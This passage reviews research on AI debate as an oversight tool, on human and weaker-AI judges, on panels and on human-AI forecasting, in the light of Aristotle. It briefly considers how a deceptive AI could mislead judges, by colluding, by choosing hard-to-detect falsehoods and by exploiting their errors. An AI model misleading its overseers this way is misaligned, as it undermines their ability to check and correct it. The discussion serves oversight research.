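Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran five experiments with 507 people. They chose ten technical topics, such as nuclear fusion and exoplanets, and wrote ten pairs of statements on each, with one true and one false statement in each pair. In one pair, the true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one is that it only supported exploratory research and then lost interest.

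Participants picked a statement, read a debate about it between two copies of the model Claude Opus 4.5, and picked again. Each debate had three turns of up to 100 words each. About half the participants started with a mistaken belief about the whole topic, such as that nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. For comparison, another group questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for whichever statement the researchers gave it, true or false.

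| What the judges did | Judges | Right at first | Right after the arguments | Right after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questioned one AI adviser | 80 people | 51.3% | 48.8% | No discussion |
| Read a debate | 92 people | 41.3% | 57.6% | No discussion |
| Read a debate, then talked in small groups | 127 people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Read a debate, then talked with two AI models | 105 people | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |
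| Voted in threes, by majority | 72 panels | 43.1% | 62.5% | No discussion |
| Voted in threes, weighted by confidence | 72 panels | 45.8% | 65.3% | No discussion |

Only the gains in the second row and the last two rows are statistically significant. Of the 92 people who read a debate and judged alone, 19 switched from the wrong statement to the right one and four switched the other way. Accuracy rose most among those who had started with the mistaken general belief, from 20% to 44%. People who questioned the single adviser became no more accurate, but their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100, a larger rise than among people who read a debate.

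These results give modest support to Aristotle's reply to the objection that only a physician can judge a physician. He argued that people without an expert's skill can still judge the expert's work. Laymen were somewhat better at telling which expert was right after hearing two of them disagree, though hearing only one expert taught them nothing useful. The support is modest because a judge who is right 57.6% of the time does little better than guessing.

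For a large crowd, however, the change could matter a lot, because it raises the average judge's chance of being right from below one half to above it. By Condorcet's formula, 101 independent judges with these accuracy rates would reach the right verdict about 4% of the time before the debate and about 94% of the time after it. A real crowd would gain less, because its members would all read the same debate and so would not be independent, but panels of three are too small to measure how much less.

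### What the panels added

The weighted vote's accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it, but this rise mainly measures the effect of the debate. The effect of pooling can be measured by comparing the panels with individuals who had also read a debate. In the three experiments that supplied the panels' members, about 59% of individuals were right after reading one, so majority voting added about four points and weighted voting about seven. Condorcet's formula gives 63% for three independent judges who are each right 59% of the time, almost exactly what the majority vote achieved.

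This comparison is rough, because the panels included only 216 of the 324 people in those experiments. The panels also never met, since Carro and colleagues assembled them afterwards from the answers of people who had read the same debate. Weighted voting beat majority voting by only two panels out of 72, so the difference may be luck.

In the weighted vote, each person's vote counted according to his stated confidence, so one judge at 90 could outvote two at 40. The ideal weights require knowing each person's competence, and confidence was a fair substitute for it. About 61% of the people who had read a debate were right, compared with 74% of the readers who put their confidence at 75 or more. This is some evidence that people have a sense of what they are competent to judge, which is one of the conditions in Hatzistavrou's reading of Aristotle. But that sense can easily fail, since the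 people who questioned a single adviser grew more confident without growing more accurate.

Groups of two to four people discussed the debate for three to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator, and their accuracy hardly changed. This result fits Aristotle's silent juries better than Waldron's deliberating assembly. But the participants had all read the same few hundred words on a subject they knew little about, so they had almost nothing to tell one another. The experiment is therefore not a fair test of discussion among people with varied experience.

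### What a far superior debater might change

The experiment provides little evidence about judges who face a system far more capable than they are. Its questions were short and factual, and participants could have settled many of them in minutes with a search engine, which the rules forbade. Designing a tax system or checking a long proof is harder because the reasoning may be too difficult to follow, even when an honest debater explains it. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their task is simple in this way and that no specialist verified the statements.

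The debaters also had fewer ways to mislead judges than a deceptive AI system might have. They could not collude, and they did not know what each judge believed, so they could not tailor their arguments to those beliefs. They had to defend fixed statements, whereas a deceptive system could choose the falsehood that people would find hardest to detect. Debaters trained to win can also learn to exploit their judges' errors.

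People may also be harder to persuade on subjects they care about. Salman Rahman and colleagues ran a similar study in 2025 with claims about COVID-19 and climate change, on which many people already hold firm views. According to Carro and colleagues, human judges gained less from debate in that study, though they also started out more accurate.

### Panels of weaker AI judges

If people cannot judge a superior AI system themselves, less capable models might do it for them. Carro and colleagues tested several as judges. The leading companies' models picked the true statement 85% to 93% of the time before any debate, presumably because the facts were in their training data. Debate significantly improved the accuracy of only one of these models, GPT-5.2, from 85% to 90%.

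Each panel had three or seven judges. The researchers told each model to start from either a true or a false belief about the topic, and one side always outnumbered the other by one. When all the judges were copies of a single model, Claude Sonnet 4, majority voting in panels of three rose only from 50.5% to 53.8%, and weighted voting from 52.5% to 55.3%. Neither gain was significant, and panels of seven copies were not significantly better than panels of three.

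Discussion pushed judges in the uniform panels toward the majority view. In panels of three, about 25% of the judges in the minority changed sides, compared with 8% of those in the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, its accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. Judges in the minority changed sides more often when they were right than when they were wrong.

Mixed panels, which drew on five models from three companies, showed the opposite pattern, and outnumbered judges who were right resisted the majority better. Mixed panels of seven were 61% accurate before they read the debate. Discussion later raised their accuracy from 58% to 64%, a significant improvement, but this was only three points above their starting accuracy. The result favours variety over numbers as the source of a group's advantage, which is how many scholars read Aristotle's feast. It does not show which kind of variety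 mattered, because the judges in the mixed panels also had different invented personalities. Nobody tested voting in mixed panels.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) offer an explanation of why debate helps some AI judges and not others. In their experiments, one model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, a copy of that model criticised or endorsed the answer, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. The critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings, by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. It did so mainly by stopping judges from approving wrong answers.

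In one of the successful pairings, the judge could solve only 12.5% of the puzzles on its own, while the model it was judging solved 62.5%. This is good evidence for a claim Marsilius took from Aristotle, that people can often judge what they could not have made. The evidence covers only puzzles, where a judge can check an alleged fault against the examples given. In the two unsuccessful pairings, the critic was hardly better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism instead of checking it. Five pairings are too few for a general rule. Still, almost all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, so a single independent objection may help nearly as much as a full debate.

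### People who expect the AI to be right

In practice, people usually know which answer the AI favours and have good reason to trust it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, recreated this situation with 192 people, using difficult questions that an older model, GPT-4, answered correctly 75% of the time. Participants were told that the model was right most of the time but not always. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. Reading the arguments didn't make them more accurate overall, but it helped on the questions the model got wrong.

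People who check a powerful AI system need help catching its mistakes. Someone who always deferred to the model would be right three times in four but would catch none of them. A rule that both sides must be heard, as in the Athenian courts, might be worth having for AI advice even if it didn't change people's average accuracy.

In a second study by Recchia and colleagues, participants looked online for evidence about the model's answers. They became more confident in those answers even when the answers were wrong, whether or not the model had guided their search.

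Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 experiment in which people working with an AI did better than either people or the AI alone. They suspect that the participants answered the questions they knew and deferred to the AI on the rest. This is a sensible way to pool knowledge, similar to what the traders who knew about the mercenaries did, but the advantage shrinks as models learn more of what people know.

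Recchia and colleagues summarise a review of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023, in which people and AI together usually did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were the better judges, but adding people tended to make the AI's decisions worse when the AI was better. The second result is the relevant one for AI systems that judge better than people, and it counts against Aristotle's claim that mixing the many with their betters improves the whole.

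### Combining human and AI judgment

People could still improve on a more accurate judge if they made different mistakes and somebody knew when to listen to them. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) measured this potential gain in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*. They asked 416 people to judge 3,957 items, including factual claims, dangerous plans by AI agents and possible lies by AI models. Committees of three, deciding by the most common answer, were right 62.5% of the time, compared with 65.3% for an AI model.

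| Who was right | Share of items |
|---|---|
| Both | 49.8% |
| Only the AI | 15.5% |
| Only the people | 12.7% |
| Neither | 22.0% |

Someone who always knew whether to believe the people or the AI would be right 78% of the time. A second AI model was a less useful partner than the people, because its errors were more closely correlated with the first model's (0.60, against 0.41 between people and a model). This supports the part of Aristotle's argument that depends on variety, since the people were slightly worse judges overall but still got many things right that the AI got wrong.

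Nobody always knows which source to believe, and Aristotle's assembly faced the same problem of weighting. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of tasks, models and confidence measures. Even when they picked the best-performing rule for each combination after seeing the results, the rules averaged 0.3 points worse than the better of the two sources alone.

The committees and the AI also often erred on the same items. The committees were right 62.5% of the time overall, but only 36.7% of the time on items the AI got wrong. These figures are close to those in the earlier imaginary case (60% and 40%), where people's objections were almost useless for detecting a system's mistakes. The comparison is inexact because some of these items had more than two possible answers. Shi and colleagues also chose tasks that were hard for the AI, which is partly why people and the AI performed about equally.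 A much better system would leave fewer mistakes for people to correct.

People's judgments were less useful as a check on the model when they had AI help. In one version, raters saw three possible answers from the model, with reasons for each. Their overall accuracy was almost the same as without help, but on items the model got wrong, it was 20.6%, compared with 36.7% without help. Shi and colleagues caution that the comparison doesn't prove the help caused the difference. The difference is what one would expect, though, if people adopted the model's errors along with its correct answers.

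Larger mixed groups have done better. Carro and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Axel Abels and Tom Lenaerts, who formed groups of 2 to 16 members and found that groups combining people and AI models outperformed groups of either kind alone. Individually, the models were more accurate than the people but less varied. In forecasting, Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues reported in 2024 that AI models became 17% to 28% more accurate when they saw the median forecast of a human crowd, and that averaging the human and AI forecasts worked better still. These are the clearest cases of human crowds improving on AI alone. They support letting the many contribute to a decision, but the AI models in these studies were not far better than the crowd.

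### Forecasting against AI

Forecasting tournaments compare people with AI more directly, because their predictions can be checked against what happens. The website Metaculus poses questions such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter, and compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs, or bots. For yes-or-no questions, it uses each team's median probability, much as Galton used the median guess of the ox's weight.

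| Season | Bot team's average score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

A year before the spring 2026 tournament, the professionals led the bots by about 20 points per question. On a yes-or-no question, a team leads by that much if it gives the eventual outcome a 61% chance when its rival gives it 50%. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the lead had shrunk to 0.26 points per question by summer 2026, a statistical tie. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot individually, down from nine in the spring.

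Pooling helped the bots up to a point. In the spring, the best bot alone trailed the professionals by 4.5 points, while teams of two to ten bots trailed by about two points. Larger teams did worse because they included weaker bots, and in the summer a team of all 274 bots trailed by 12 points. This counts against Landemore's claim that numbers trump ability, at least when a tournament has shown which members are able and the new questions resemble the old ones.

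The professionals are a small group with excellent records, so they are much more like Aristotle's few best than his many. Metaculus also pools the forecasts of everyone on the site. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, AI models were approaching the accuracy of this larger crowd by May 2026 but were still well behind the professionals. So in this contest the few best, once they pooled their judgments, did better than the many. The result goes against Aristotle, even though people who use a forecasting website probably know more than average about the questions.

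In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines, as the news agency AFP reported the following month. No AI had won it before. De Neufville, who works with a company that makes AI forecasters, noted in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that AI held five of the top ten places in late August. But the Cup ranks individual entrants, so it does not test whether a pooled human judgment could have beaten the winners. Some AI entrants in such contests pool judgments internally. The maker of the bot that won Metaculus's spring bot tournament says that it runs several kinds of research side by side and combines the results of repeated forecasts. Such a program resembles the man with many senses that Aristotle described, but is better coordinated.

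Some AI forecasts may also depend on human crowds. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best AI forecasters had probably caught up with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. Good Judgment's reply, *Not So Fast*, objects that an AI anchored to market prices will move whenever the market moves. It describes a case in which the company's forecasters ignored a burst of news about interest rates, because the central bank had given no signal, and turned out to be right. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, so it has an interest in the answer, but its objection matters for the argument about the many because a market price pools traders' judgments. If an AI starts from that price, its success depends partly on them, and it might forecast less well if people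 stopped forming their own opinions.

All these contests test prediction, where Plato gives the cook the advantage, so they don't test Aristotle's claim that the dinner guest is the better judge of the result. They also leave out much of the prediction that politics requires. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists conditional forecasts, such as how an election victory for one party would change the chance of a stock market crash, among the things researchers have still to test. An assembly deciding whether to go to war needs two such forecasts, one for war and one for peace, but it can check only one of them against what happens.
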